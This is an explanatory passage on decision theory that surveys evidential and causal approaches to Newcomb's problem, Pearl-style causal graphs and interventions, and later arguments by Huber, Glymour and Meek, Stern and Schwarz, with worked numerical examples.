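Jeffrey tried another way to make EDT recommend two-boxing. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed that agents should make only ratifiable choices. A choice is ratifiable if no other act has a higher expected utility, assuming the agent has finally decided on that choice. Suppose that the predictor tracks decisions. If the agent assumes that she has decided on one box, the million is 99% likely, so taking both boxes is worth $991,000 and taking one is worth $990,000. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable. If she assumes that she has decided on two boxes, taking both is worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. The calculation uses only conditional probabilities, but it assumes that the agent could decide on one act and perform another, and that the act carries no information about the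 prediction beyond what the decision carries. The second assumption is false if the predictor also foresees last-minute slips, and Jeffrey's proposal then fails for the same reason as Eells's.

Some problems have no ratifiable option. In a case from Gibbard and Harper's paper, a man knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that the city was fixed in advance by a reliable prediction of where he will go. Whichever city he decides on, he should expect Death to be there and wish to be in the other. CDT has the same problem, because it uses his present credence about where Death will be, and that credence changes as he makes up his mind.

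Newcomb's problem hides this instability, because two boxes stay $1,000 ahead however the credence moves. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example in which it shows. An agent must take one of three boxes, red, green or transparent, after a predictor has filled them as follows:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
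| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If she starts with equal credence in the three predictions, red is best under CDT, at about £103. But leaning towards red makes her more confident that the predictor expected red, and then green looks better. If she leans far enough towards green, the transparent box looks better than either of the others. Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) studies agents who keep revising like this until they have no reason to revise further. In this case, an agent who trusts the predictor completely can stop revising when she is two-thirds confident that it expected red and one-third confident that it expected green, because red and green are then both worth £110.

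That resting point depends on the prizes. If the £130 prize alone is raised to £140, the resting point moves to equal confidence in red and green, with both boxes worth £105. Changing the prize does not causally influence a prediction already made, but it changes what the agent expects to do and therefore what she should think the predictor foresaw. Fusco describes this as a modest exception to the Humean view that what people believe should not depend on what they want. So even if a theory separates a counterfactual module from a utility calculation, and weights its dependency hypotheses by unconditional credence, the probabilities going into the calculation can depend on the utilities.

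## 1993 to 2000: how causal graphs calculate an intervention

The causal formulas from the 1970s and 1980s require probabilities for what would happen if an agent acted, but they do not include a way to calculate them. In the 1990s three philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a general method. It takes a probability distribution and a diagram of what causes what, and yields the distribution that would result from an intervention. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993), in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, wanted to predict what a policy such as a smoking ban would do, using records from a population without the ban. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, had a similar aim, and neither work was mainly concerned with Newcomb's problem.

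### Arrows and factors

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly causes. *Decision theory: Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the number of people at a beach as an example:

Season → Sunshine → Beach-goers ← Day of the week

Sunshine and the day of the week are the parents of the number of beach-goers, which is a descendant of all three other variables. The graph is acyclic, meaning no route along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

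A missing arrow is also an assumption. This graph has no arrow from season to beach-goers, so the season can affect their number only through the weather. That is false wherever schools close for the summer, and anyone who wanted accurate predictions would have to add the arrow.

Each variable comes with its probabilities given its parents. Multiplying these together gives the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination of values:

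P(season, day, sunshine, crowd) = P(season) × P(day) × P(sunshine | season) × P(crowd | sunshine, day)

In general, with the product running over all the variables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The graph for the smoking gene is Smoking ← Gene → Cancer. The probability that someone carries the gene, smokes and gets cancer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, which matches the 200 such people in the population of 1,000. A distribution over three yes-or-no variables normally takes seven numbers to describe. Five are enough here (one for the gene, two for smoking and two for cancer) because of the assumption, built into the graph, that smoking makes no difference to cancer among carriers or among non-carriers.

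### The Causal Markov Condition

This factorisation is correct if the distribution satisfies the Causal Markov Condition, under which each variable is probabilistically independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. In the smoking story, once we know whether somebody carries the gene, learning that they smoke does not change our estimate of their cancer risk.

Spirtes and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever the variables in the graph, together with unlisted factors that are independent of one another, determine each variable's value. So when the condition seems to fail, it is usually because someone has left out a common cause. They discuss a 1903 example by the statistician Udny Yule. Suppose that half of fathers and half of sons have some attribute, that only a tenth of mothers and daughters have it, and that nobody inherits it. If we mix father–son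 and mother–daughter pairs in equal numbers, 30% of all the children have the attribute, but 43% of the children whose parent has it do. The attribute looks inherited because sex is a common cause of the parent's attribute and the child's.

Philosophers have offered counterexamples, but many of them leave a relevant variable out of the graph. One concerns a television with an unreliable switch. Even if we know that the switch is on, hearing sound makes a picture more likely, although the sound does not cause the picture. Spirtes and colleagues answer that the graph needs another node for whether the circuit is closed. Once we know whether it is closed, the sound gives no further information about the picture.

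Quantum mechanics poses a harder problem for the condition. Measurements on some pairs of particles are correlated even when the particles are far apart, and experiments show that no common cause can explain this unless influences can act instantaneously at a distance. Spirtes and colleagues accept that the condition appears to fail here, but they point out that people still use classical physics to compute orbits. They also argue that if we gave up the condition everywhere, a correlation between treatment and recovery in a randomised experiment would never call for a causal explanation. This reply seems good enough when the variables are genes and cigarettes. In Newcomb's problem, neither the choice nor the prediction affects the other, so the condition implies that a common cause, such as the agent's character or the state of her brain, explains the predictor's success.

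### Chains, common causes and colliders

Three variables in a row can form three patterns, and what we learn about the middle one has different effects in each.

| Pattern | Example | If we don't know the middle variable | If we know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Season → Sunshine → Beach-goers | The outer two are correlated | They are independent |
| Common cause | Smoking ← Gene → Cancer | The outer two are correlated | They are independent |
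| Collider | Battery → Car starts ← Fuel | The outer two are independent | They are correlated |

The collider is the surprising case, and Spirtes and colleagues illustrate it with a car example from an earlier book by Pearl. Suppose that the battery is dead on 10% of mornings, that the tank is empty on 10% of mornings, that these are independent, and that the car starts unless the battery is dead or the tank is empty. It then fails to start on 19% of mornings. When it fails, the probability of an empty tank rises from 10% to 10/19, or about 53%. If the driver then finds that the battery is fine, the probability rises to 100%, and if she finds that it is dead, it falls back to 10%. The battery has no influence on the fuel, but once she knows that the car won't start, the state of each is evidence about the other.

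Pearl's test of d-separation extends this to graphs of any size. A path between two variables is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if at least one of the following is true:

- The path contains a variable in Z that is not a collider on that path.
- The path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

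Z d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them. The Causal Markov Condition then implies that X and Y are independent given Z. Spirtes and colleagues compare the variables on a path to valves in a pipe. A collider is closed until we condition on it or on one of its effects, and every other variable is open until we condition on it.

### Setting a variable

To intervene on X, written do(x), one deletes every arrow that points into X and gives X the value x. In the factorisation, this means dropping the factor P(x | parents of X) and keeping all the others:

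P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(x)) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ), with the product running over every variable except X.

This applies to combinations in which X has the chosen value, and all other combinations get probability zero. In 1995 Pearl wrote "set(x)" and put a check mark over the x; the "do" notation came later. The basic idea is older than the graphs. In 1960 the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed representing an intervention by wiping out an equation.

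The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the gas on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone then sets the flame to low by a method that bypasses the gas and the igniter, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leave the other equations alone. The meat comes out rare and the gas level is still high.

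The calculation depends on the assumption that the act replaces one mechanism and leaves the rest unchanged. Spirtes and colleagues contrast a smoking ban that everyone obeys with a tax on cigarettes. The ban removes the influence of income on smoking, but under the tax income still affects who smokes, so the arrow from income to smoking has to stay. The method also does not cover an act that reverses an arrow. For example, a car's engine normally turns the wheels, but when the car rolls downhill the wheels can turn the engine.

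### The adjustment formula

Suppose that Z influences both X and Y, and that X may influence Y as well. The formula for an intervention follows in three steps:

1. The graph gives P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z).
2. Intervening on X removes the middle factor, so P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) × P(y | x, z).
3. Adding up over the values of Z gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z).

Conditioning gives P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x), which differs from the intervention formula only in the weights. With the gene as Z, the intervention formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 30% for both acts, as before. It has the same form as the formula Skyrms proposed for CDT, with Z as the factors that the agent cannot influence.

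One still has to decide which variables to adjust for. Pearl's back-door criterion allows a set Z if Z contains no descendant of X and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. The figures below, which the statistician Edward Simpson invented in 1951, show why the choice of variables matters.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 survive (62%) | 4 of 7 survive (57%) |
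| Women | 12 of 27 survive (44%) | 2 of 5 survive (40%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 survive (50%) | 6 of 12 survive (50%) |

Treated patients survive at a higher rate than untreated patients among men and among women, but not in the whole group. Treatment does not affect anyone's sex, so sex satisfies the criterion if there are no other common causes. Of the 52 patients, 20 are men and 32 are women. Weighting the survival rates for men and women by these numbers gives an overall rate of 51% if everyone gets the treatment and 47% if nobody does, so the treatment helps.

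The same numbers could instead come from a table whose rows are patients with low and high blood pressure a week after treatment. If treatment affects blood pressure, the row variable is a descendant of the treatment and we must not adjust for it. We should then use the bottom row, which gives 50% for both options, so the treatment makes no overall difference. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the treatment needs to know which graph is right, but cannot learn this from the table.

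### One distribution, several graphs

The smoking figures have the same ambiguity. If we ignore the gene, 21% of the population smoke and get cancer, 29% smoke and don't, 9% abstain and get cancer, and 41% abstain and don't. At least three graphs can produce exactly this distribution.

| Graph | P(cancer \| do(smoke)) | P(cancer \| do(abstain)) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking ← Gene → Cancer | 30% | 30% |
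| Smoking → Cancer | 42% | 18% |
| Cancer → Smoking | 30% | 30% |

In the graph Smoking → Cancer, smoking has no parents, so intervening on it deletes no arrows. The intervention drops the factor P(smoking) and leaves P(cancer | smoking), so the risk of cancer is 42% for smokers and 18% for abstainers. The graph Cancer → Smoking represents Fisher's other suggestion, that incipient cancer leads people to smoke. In that graph, making somebody smoke would not change their risk of cancer.

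So two people with the same data can agree on every conditional probability for smoking and cancer and still disagree about what smoking would do. If both follow CDT and have the utilities from the original example, the one who believes in the gene should smoke and the one who believes that smoking causes cancer should abstain. Pearl uses pairs of models like this to prove that an effect can't be calculated from a given graph and observed distribution, by showing that two models fit both but imply different effects.

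Measuring the gene helps, but it does not settle whether smoking causes cancer. Smoking and cancer are independent given the gene, which suggests that smoking has no direct effect on cancer. But the chain Smoking → Gene → Cancer implies the same independence and can produce the same distribution over all three variables. In that graph, smoking would change people's genes, and making everyone smoke would give 42% of them cancer. The frequencies do not rule this graph out, but we reject it because people have their genes before they start smoking.

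Patterns in data can still rule out some graphs. We can distinguish a collider from a chain or a common cause because a collider's two causes are independent until we condition on it. To draw conclusions from such patterns, Spirtes and colleagues assume Faithfulness, the condition that the distribution has only the independences that the graph implies. Simpson's table with men and women violates this assumption, because the treatment affects survival but the different mix of patients in the two columns exactly cancels the effect. Such cancellation requires very particular numbers, so Faithfulness is usually a reasonable assumption, though not a certain one.

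Sometimes measuring another variable also helps. In one of Pearl's examples, smoking deposits tar in the lungs, nobody can observe the gene, and smoking affects cancer only through the tar. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar deposits, and that the gene affects tar only by making people smoke. Consider two possible sets of cancer rates:

| | Smokers with tar | Smokers without | Non-smokers with tar | Non-smokers without |
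|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tar is harmless | 42% | 42% | 18% | 18% |
| Tar does the damage | 45% | 15% | 45% | 15% |

In both rows, the cancer rate is again 42% for smokers and 18% for non-smokers. To find the effect of tar, we can adjust for smoking, which blocks the path from tar back through smoking and the gene to cancer. Half the population smokes, so in the first row the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 42% + 0.5 × 18% = 30% with or without tar, and making people smoke would not change it. In the second row, the rate would be 45% with tar and 15% without. Making people smoke would then lead to a rate of 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 15% = 42%, and making them abstain would lead to 18%. Pearl calls this the front-door criterion, and it gives the right answer in both cases without observing the gene.

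But this result depends on the arrows missing from the graph. If smoking also caused cancer by some route other than tar, the calculation could be wrong, and the data on these three variables might not reveal the error. Pearl says the basic limitation of his methods is that their results rest on causal assumptions that observational studies usually cannot test. In a comment printed with the paper, David Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote that epidemiologists are wisely cautious because they doubt such assumptions.

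An agent who is unsure which graph is right can spread her credence over several. Spirtes and colleagues suggest something like this for degrees of belief. The Causal Markov Condition then applies to what she believes given each graph, and her overall beliefs need not satisfy it. Suppose the woman deciding whether to smoke has credence r in Smoking → Cancer and the rest in the gene graph. Her average risk under intervention is then 30% plus 12r percentage points if she smokes, and 30% minus 12r points if she abstains. With her utilities, the expected utility of smoking exceeds that of abstaining by 10 − 24r units, so under CDT she should abstain once r is above 5/12. A follower of CDT who has read Fisher's letters may therefore still have good reason to abstain. Under EDT she should abstain whatever r is, because both graphs have the same conditional probabilities.

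### Reading a graph as an agent

To use a graph for a decision, an agent must pick the node that her choice sets. Her options are the possible values of that node. The right node is not always obvious, as the LessWrong post shows with Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent's disposition influences both her choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines whether the million is in the box. If she treats her choice as the node to set, she deletes the arrow from her disposition to her choice. The probability of the million is then the same for both acts, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If she treats her disposition as the node to set, the prediction changes with it. If her choice always follows her disposition, the two acts then get the same values as under EDT. The rules for deleting arrows are the same in both cases and do not determine which node to set.

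The agent first conditions on what she has already observed, such as the result of a genetic test, and then works out what each act would do. But she must not hold an observation fixed if her act could change the thing observed. For example, a cook who sees raw meat on an unlit grill should not conclude that it would still be raw after an hour over a high flame.

An intervention affects other variables only through the arrows leading out of the act, so any variable that is not a descendant of the act keeps the probability it had before. This makes the two-boxer's ban on backtracking precise.

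The arrows into the act show what else the act may indicate. The agent can delete them for the calculation without forgetting them. P(outcome | act) and P(outcome | do(act)) can differ if an open path between the act and the outcome starts with an arrow into the act. Otherwise they are equal, and EDT and CDT agree. The tickle defence of EDT is a claim about these paths. In the graph Smoking ← Desire ← Gene → Cancer, conditioning on the desire blocks the only path between smoking and cancer. Adding an arrow straight from the gene to smoking would leave a second path open.

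### Huber's result: intervening as a kind of conditioning

The philosopher Franz Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that intervening is a form of conditioning. In his view, someone who observes that X has the value x learns only that x is true, whereas someone who intervenes learns that x has been made true, which is a stronger claim. An agent should condition on everything she learns, and conditioning on the stronger claim gives her the intervention probabilities.

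Adding 100 people to the original 1,000 shows how this works. Half of the newcomers carry the gene, and a lottery makes all 100 smoke. Of these, 25 carriers and 5 non-carriers get cancer. There are now 600 smokers, of whom 240 get cancer.

- P(cancer | the person smokes) = 240/600 = 40%
- P(cancer | the lottery made the person smoke) = 30/100 = 30%

Both are ordinary conditional probabilities, but their conditions differ. Everyone the lottery made smoke is a smoker, while most smokers were not in the lottery. So P(y | do(x)) can be a conditional probability without being equal to P(y | x). The lottery must also select people independently of their genes. If it had picked only carriers, half of the people it made smoke would have got cancer. Huber's proof includes this requirement by giving the background factors the same probabilities whether or not anyone intervenes.

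The general idea was already available in the 1990s. Spirtes and colleagues added a variable for whether a smoking ban is in force and conditioned on its being "on", and Pearl remarked that treating interventions as extra variables is equivalent to deleting equations. Huber also gives a formula without an extra variable:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, u) × P(u)

Here u runs over the settings of the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. Every term contains a conditional probability, but the weights are P(u) instead of P(u | x), the same difference as in the adjustment formula. Huber says that the formula needs no causal assumptions beyond the division into exogenous and other variables, but that division already assumes a good deal. Calling the gene exogenous rules out the graph in which smoking changes people's genes, a graph that the frequencies could not exclude.

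These models also raise a technical difficulty, because their exogenous variables together determine everything else, including whether the person smokes. If u is a setting in which she abstains, then "she smokes, and u" has probability zero, and P(y | x, u) is undefined. Huber recognises that probabilities can be undefined and assumes that the usual precautions take care of this. Huber's companion paper, *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, has a better solution. It starts with a distribution that gives positive probability to every combination of values, including those that violate the model's equations. The agent can then condition on the proposition that things are as they would be if an intervention had made x true. This proposition implies x, but x does not generally imply it.

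The same paper connects interventions with imaging, the method that Sobel and Joyce use for CDT. Conditioning on smoking in the original population discards the 500 abstainers and leaves 500 smokers, 80% of them carriers. Imaging moves each abstainer's share of the probability to a possibility where that person smokes but has the same genes. This gives 1,000 smokers, of whom 500 are carriers and 300 get cancer. In acyclic models, do(smoke) gives exactly the same result as imaging.

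Huber concludes that the version of CDT that uses interventions is a form of EDT in which the agent conditions on all her evidence, which normally includes the fact that she brings the act about herself. The mathematics supports this if her evidence includes an intervention. But in the smoking story the original 500 smokers also lit their own cigarettes, and 80% of them carry the gene. To use the 30% figure, the woman needs a reason to think that her choice resembles the lottery's rather than theirs. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, had argued in 1994 that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT comes from this difference between an event and an action to bring it about.

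## Since 1994: the claim that the two camps disagree only about what a choice is

Glymour and Meek concluded that defenders of EDT and CDT disagree about what happens when a person makes a decision, rather than about the rules of rational choice. In their view, both camps can use Jeffrey's formula. Someone who thinks of a decision as an ordinary event should condition on the act, and someone who thinks of it as an intervention should condition on the intervention. If they are right, philosophers had misunderstood their own disagreement for 25 years.

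Glymour and Meek write that "nothing but an ordinary calculation of the maximum expected utility is required", a passage quoted in Stern's *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016). They did not say which view of decisions is correct, but Pearl did. He argued in 2009 that common sense requires agents to treat all their choices as interventions. He avoided the name "causal decision theory" because it suggests that there could be a noncausal decision theory.

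### How an intervention leads to two boxes

The argument adds one variable to the graph of Newcomb's problem:

Intervention → Choice ← Disposition → Prediction → Million

The new variable stands for a cause of the choice that has no causes within the graph and directly affects nothing else. One of its values makes the agent take one box, another makes her take two, and a third leaves the choice to her disposition. Two-boxing then follows in three steps:

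1. The path from the intervention to the million passes through the choice, which is a collider, so the path is closed as long as the agent has no evidence yet about what she will choose.
2. By the Causal Markov Condition, the intervention is therefore independent of the million. If the million is there with probability p, that probability is still p given that she intervenes to take one box, and also given that she intervenes to take two.
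3. Jeffrey's formula then gives the same values as CDT, with two boxes ahead by $1,000 whatever p is.

With a 99% accurate predictor, the two ways of conditioning compare as follows:

| What the agent conditions on | P(million), one box | P(million), two boxes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | 99% | 1% | One box, by $979,000 |
| The intervention | p | p | Two boxes, by $1,000 |

This view appeals to two-boxers because they can accept that people should do whatever makes their desired results most probable, a principle that is hard to argue with, and still take both boxes. Unlike Eells's defence of EDT, it also does not require the agent to know her own inclinations.

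The difficulty is that an agent in Newcomb's problem has little reason to believe she is intervening. The predictor is right about 99% of people, and nothing suggests that she is an exception. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* sets out a reply that two-boxers can give. On this reply, a choice is genuine only if no other factor in the graph causes it, and the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent should therefore set aside the possibility that she is not intervening, however likely it is, and do what is best on the assumption that she is intervening.

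This reply undermines the claim that the two camps share their principles. A one-boxer could accept everything it says about causes and still ask why she should ignore the possibility she considers most likely. She might do both calculations and weight them by her confidence that she is intervening. Taking both boxes would then have the higher weighted value only if she were more than 979/980 (about 99.9%) confident that she was intervening. The advice to ignore the other possibility therefore makes a great difference, and it is advice about how to choose, not a fact about causes.

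Stern considers this weighted rule in the 2016 dissertation and rejects it for a different reason. In Stern's example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for her zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes yellowish skin and fatigue, and a weird obsession with Halloween causes yellowish skin and unpopularity at school. Moriah knows that her decision has nothing to do with her iron levels, but she suspects that it may come from such an obsession, so she is not sure that she is intervening. The part of the weighted rule that covers not intervening conditions on having yellowish skin, which also raises the probability of iron deficiency. The rule therefore counts possible fatigue against the costume, although Moriah knows that it is irrelevant to her decision. She needs a separate degree of confidence for each factor that might influence her decision. *Decision and Intervention* (Stern 2019) offers a more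 general rule for such cases.

### Choices without interventions

An agent may also know that no intervention is available. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a predictor that makes mistakes only because it has an imperfect view of the agent's disposition. The disposition fully determines what she does, so her choice has no outside cause that could serve as the intervention, and she can condition only on the act.

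She still seems to have a decision to make. Anyone who denies this has to say that real choices require libertarian free will, the ability to choose in a way that earlier causes do not settle. Schwarz replies that it is controversial whether this idea makes sense, and that robots face decisions too, though almost nobody thinks they have such freedom. Many people are interested in decision theory because they want to program artificial agents, and a theory that applied only to agents with libertarian free will would be no use to them.

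In 2016, Stern made a similar observation about a predictor that cannot be wrong. If an outside cause could change the choice without changing the prediction, the prediction could be wrong, so no such cause can exist. The same holds if the predictor is right 95% of the time and its errors are pure chance, with no hidden factor behind them. Stern argued that the agent should then condition on the act. With the 95% predictor, this gives an expected $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking two, so she should take one.

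Stern also argued that this is a real decision. What the agent will do may already be settled, but she doesn't know what it is. There is arguably a truth now about what each of us will do in five minutes, and we still deliberate. On this view, EDT is right about some predictors and CDT about others. *The Chances of Choices* explores the other option, that an agent who is certain she is not intervening has no genuine choice. Causal decision theorists will probably like neither option, since the first recommends taking one box and the second gives the agent no advice.

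Even if the choice has an outside cause, that cause may be the wrong kind. In Schwarz's next example, random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. The fluctuations are independent of her disposition and affect the outcome only through her act, so they count as interventions in the technical sense. But they do not depend on her beliefs or desires. By conditioning on them, she would learn how good it would be if her arm twitched towards one box, which is not what she is trying to decide. Glymour and Meek's argument therefore needs the extra premise that the outside cause is the agent's own decision, which the definition of an intervention does not guarantee.

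### Uncertain chances bring the correlation back

Even if every decision is an intervention, two-boxing still depends on applying the Causal Markov Condition to the agent's degrees of belief. The condition is plausible for objective chances, but an agent who does not know the chances can reasonably have beliefs that violate it.

Schwarz gives an example with the smoking gene. The agent is certain that smoking does not cause cancer, and that her decision is an outside cause of whether she smokes. She has two hypotheses about the chances and is 50% confident in each. On hypothesis H1, the chance that she decides to smoke is 90%, and so is the chance that she gets cancer. On H2, both chances are 10%. The decision and the cancer are independent on each hypothesis. To keep the arithmetic simple, let her always intervene, either to smoke or to abstain. Out of 1,000 equally likely cases, 500 for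 each hypothesis, we get:

| | Decides to smoke | Decides to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 450, of whom 405 get cancer | 50, of whom 45 get cancer |
| H2 | 50, of whom 5 get cancer | 450, of whom 45 get cancer |
| Total | 500, of whom 410 get cancer (82%) | 500, of whom 90 get cancer (18%) |

In the H1 row, the cancer rate is 90% in both columns, and in the H2 row it is 10% in both. But deciding to smoke is evidence for H1. It raises her confidence in H1 from 50% to 90%, and her probability of cancer rises with it:

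- Before she decides: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- Given that she decides to smoke: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

With the usual utilities, −100 for cancer and 10 for smoking, Jeffrey's formula gives −72 for deciding to smoke and −18 for deciding to abstain. So she abstains, even though she is certain that neither the act nor the decision affects whether she gets cancer. Conditioning on interventions was supposed to avoid this recommendation.

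The numbers don't have to be this extreme. In Stern's dissertation, the chance of one event is either 40% or 60%, and the chance of a second is either 20% or 80%. Learning that the second event happened raises the probability of the first from 50% to 56%, and learning that it didn't happen lowers it to 44%. If the first event were cancer and the second were the decision to smoke, that gap of 12 percentage points would mean a loss of 12 units, more than the 10 gained from smoking.

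The example may seem like a trick, because it is odd for the chance of a decision to go together with the chance of a disease. *The Chances of Choices* has a more natural one. Two meteorologists have made forecasts for the same day. The pessimist puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai at 80% each, and the optimist puts both at 40%. You know that one of them has the chances right, and you think each is equally likely to be the one. If it then rains in New Orleans, your probability that the pessimist is right should rise from one-half to two-thirds, and your probability of bad air in Shanghai should rise from 60% to about 67%. You can make this inference while being certain that the weather in one city has no effect on the air in the other.

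Looking for a missing common cause does not save the Causal Markov Condition for beliefs here. It was the right answer to Yule's example because the missing variable was sex, and Yule's population really did contain both sexes. Here only one forecaster has the right chances, so a common cause would have no variation in the world to explain, only somebody's uncertainty. Stern adds that the reasoning works equally well if one replaces bad air with a European team winning the World Cup.

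Another defence is to stop the agent from averaging the two chance distributions. Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu proposed in 2019 that she could keep them as a set, without combining them into a single degree of belief. Each member of the set satisfies the condition. This may be sensible for an agent who has no opinion about which distribution is right. But someone who is 50% confident that a coin is fair and 50% confident that it has two heads can surely be 75% confident of heads, and the agent in Schwarz's example has the same kind of opinions about H1 and H2.

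Stern says that Glymour and Meek mentioned a version of this problem in 1994 but did not fully appreciate how much it damages their thesis. Schwarz thinks it refutes the thesis, and that seems right for the thesis as Glymour and Meek stated it. An agent can regard every decision as an intervention, follow Jeffrey's formula exactly, and still not do what CDT recommends.

### Interventionist decision theory

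The simplest repair is to stop the act from counting as evidence about the chances. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, does this by going back to Lewis's formula, which weights dependency hypotheses by their unconditional probabilities. Stern replaces Lewis's complete dependency hypotheses with causal models, each of which combines a graph with a set of chances. With K for a causal model and O for an outcome, Schwarz writes the rule out in a form equivalent to this:

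EU(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(O | do(A), K) × U(O)]

In the smoking example, the agent does a separate calculation for each hypothesis and then averages:

| | Decide to smoke | Decide to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| H1 (50%) | 10 − 90 = −80 | −90 |
| H2 (50%) | 10 − 10 = 0 | −10 |
| Average | −40 | −50 |

Smoking is again better by 10 units. The previous section's calculation for a woman unsure whether smoking causes cancer had the same form, since it averaged over two graphs with weights that did not depend on the act.

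Stern's motive was partly practical. Joyce had objected that Lewis's hypotheses are too detailed for people to use. A causal model can be much smaller, since it needs only the variables that matter for the decision and any common causes of those variables. Using one also avoids the dispute over how to read counterfactuals, because the agent can reason directly from what causes what.

This repair gives up the thesis it was meant to rescue. Its rule uses Lewis's weights instead of Jeffrey's, so followers of EDT and CDT no longer share a formula, as Stern accepts. The rule also keeps the assumption that choices are interventions, so the worry about agents who have no intervention available still applies.

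Schwarz noticed that the rule now has two safeguards against misleading correlations, unconditional weights and interventions, and asked whether it needs both. In Newcomb's problem, suppose one hypothesis is that the million is in the box and another is that it isn't. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more under either hypothesis, even if the agent conditions on the ordinary act. Schwarz concluded that interventions are redundant here, and that dropping them also removes the objections about determined choices and muscle twitches. The resulting theory is essentially that of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

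*IDT again* explains that a conversation with Stern changed Schwarz's mind about part of this. If a hypothesis makes it certain that the million is in the box, then the prediction makes no difference to the million in that model. An arrow between them therefore violates the Minimality Condition, which forbids any arrow that one could delete without breaking the Causal Markov Condition. Many writers on causal models treat Minimality as an axiom. One could keep the arrow by adopting unusual conditional probabilities, on which taking one box is no evidence about the prediction, but these probabilities would already have the causal facts built into them.

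A user of orthodox causal models therefore seems to have only one model of Newcomb's problem, at least when she knows how accurate the predictor is, so she has nothing to average over. Whether she takes two boxes then depends entirely on whether she can treat her decision as an intervention, and she should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever she decides. Schwarz infers that even Stern's rule recommends acting on a mere correlation here. Stern could answer that a genuine choice must be an intervention, but this leads back to the disagreement about determined choices.

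Lewis and Skyrms avoid this problem because their formula doesn't require dependency hypotheses to satisfy Minimality. They can include "the million is there whatever she does" as a hypothesis. Causal models may still help an agent work out what depends on what, but they don't seem able to replace dependency hypotheses without some adjustment.

### Knowing an effect in advance

The derivation of two-boxing assumed that the agent has no evidence about anything her decision affects. Hitchcock extended Glymour and Meek's approach to what philosophers call exotic choices, in which the agent does have such evidence, from a crystal ball or a time traveller.

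Hitchcock's method sometimes works well. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern illustrates it with a world in which smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs. An oracle tells a woman that her lungs will blacken. Suppose that half of people with blackened lungs get cancer, whatever blackened them. Her risk is then 50% whether or not she smokes, so with the usual utilities, smoking has an expected utility of −40 and abstaining −50. Smoking seems reasonable for her, since her lungs will blacken either way.

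The agent must suppose that she intervenes before she conditions on the oracle's report, because the report is about how her lungs will be after whatever she decides. If she conditioned first, she would take the report to mean that her lungs would blacken if she made no decision at all, and abstaining might still appear to prevent that. With an ordinary observation of the present, such as the cook's sight of raw meat on the grill, conditioning comes first.

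Hitchcock treats a time-travel case from the philosopher Andy Egan in a similar way. An agent with a time machine can send fire engines to save the Library of Alexandria, or go back and steal one precious book before it burns. She knows from history that the library burned. The outcome variable has three values (no books saved, one book saved, all books saved), and her knowledge rules out the last. Sending the fire engines would therefore achieve nothing, but she might succeed in stealing a book, so she should try that.

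Older versions of CDT differ on whether the woman with the oracle should smoke. According to Stern, Howard Sobel's version implies that she should abstain, because smoking would raise the chance of cancer even if the actual outcome is already certain. Lewis's version implies that she should smoke. Hitchcock's method has the advantage of producing Lewis's answer without extra assumptions, by conditioning on what she knows.

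The trouble starts when the known effect is a collider. In a case from *The Chances of Choices*, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can cause this, and so can a dangerous genetic condition. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. The following figures are invented, for 1,000 pregnancies in which 100 babies have the condition and all of those are underweight:

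| | Underweight with the condition | Underweight without it | Share of underweight babies with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the mothers smoke | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| None of them smoke | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Smoking doesn't prevent the genetic condition, since 100 babies have it in each row. It only adds 200 underweight babies without the condition. But once the woman knows that her baby will be underweight, deciding to smoke lowers her probability that the baby has the condition from 50% to 25%. Treating the decision as an intervention doesn't change this, because learning the birthweight opens the path Intervention → Smoking → Birthweight ← Gene. If the condition is bad enough, she should take up smoking according to Jeffrey's formula, but not according to CDT.

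A similar pattern exists in real data. Underweight babies of mothers who smoke have a lower death rate than underweight babies of mothers who don't. The difference arises because other causes of low birthweight tend to be more dangerous than smoking, so it is not a reason to smoke.

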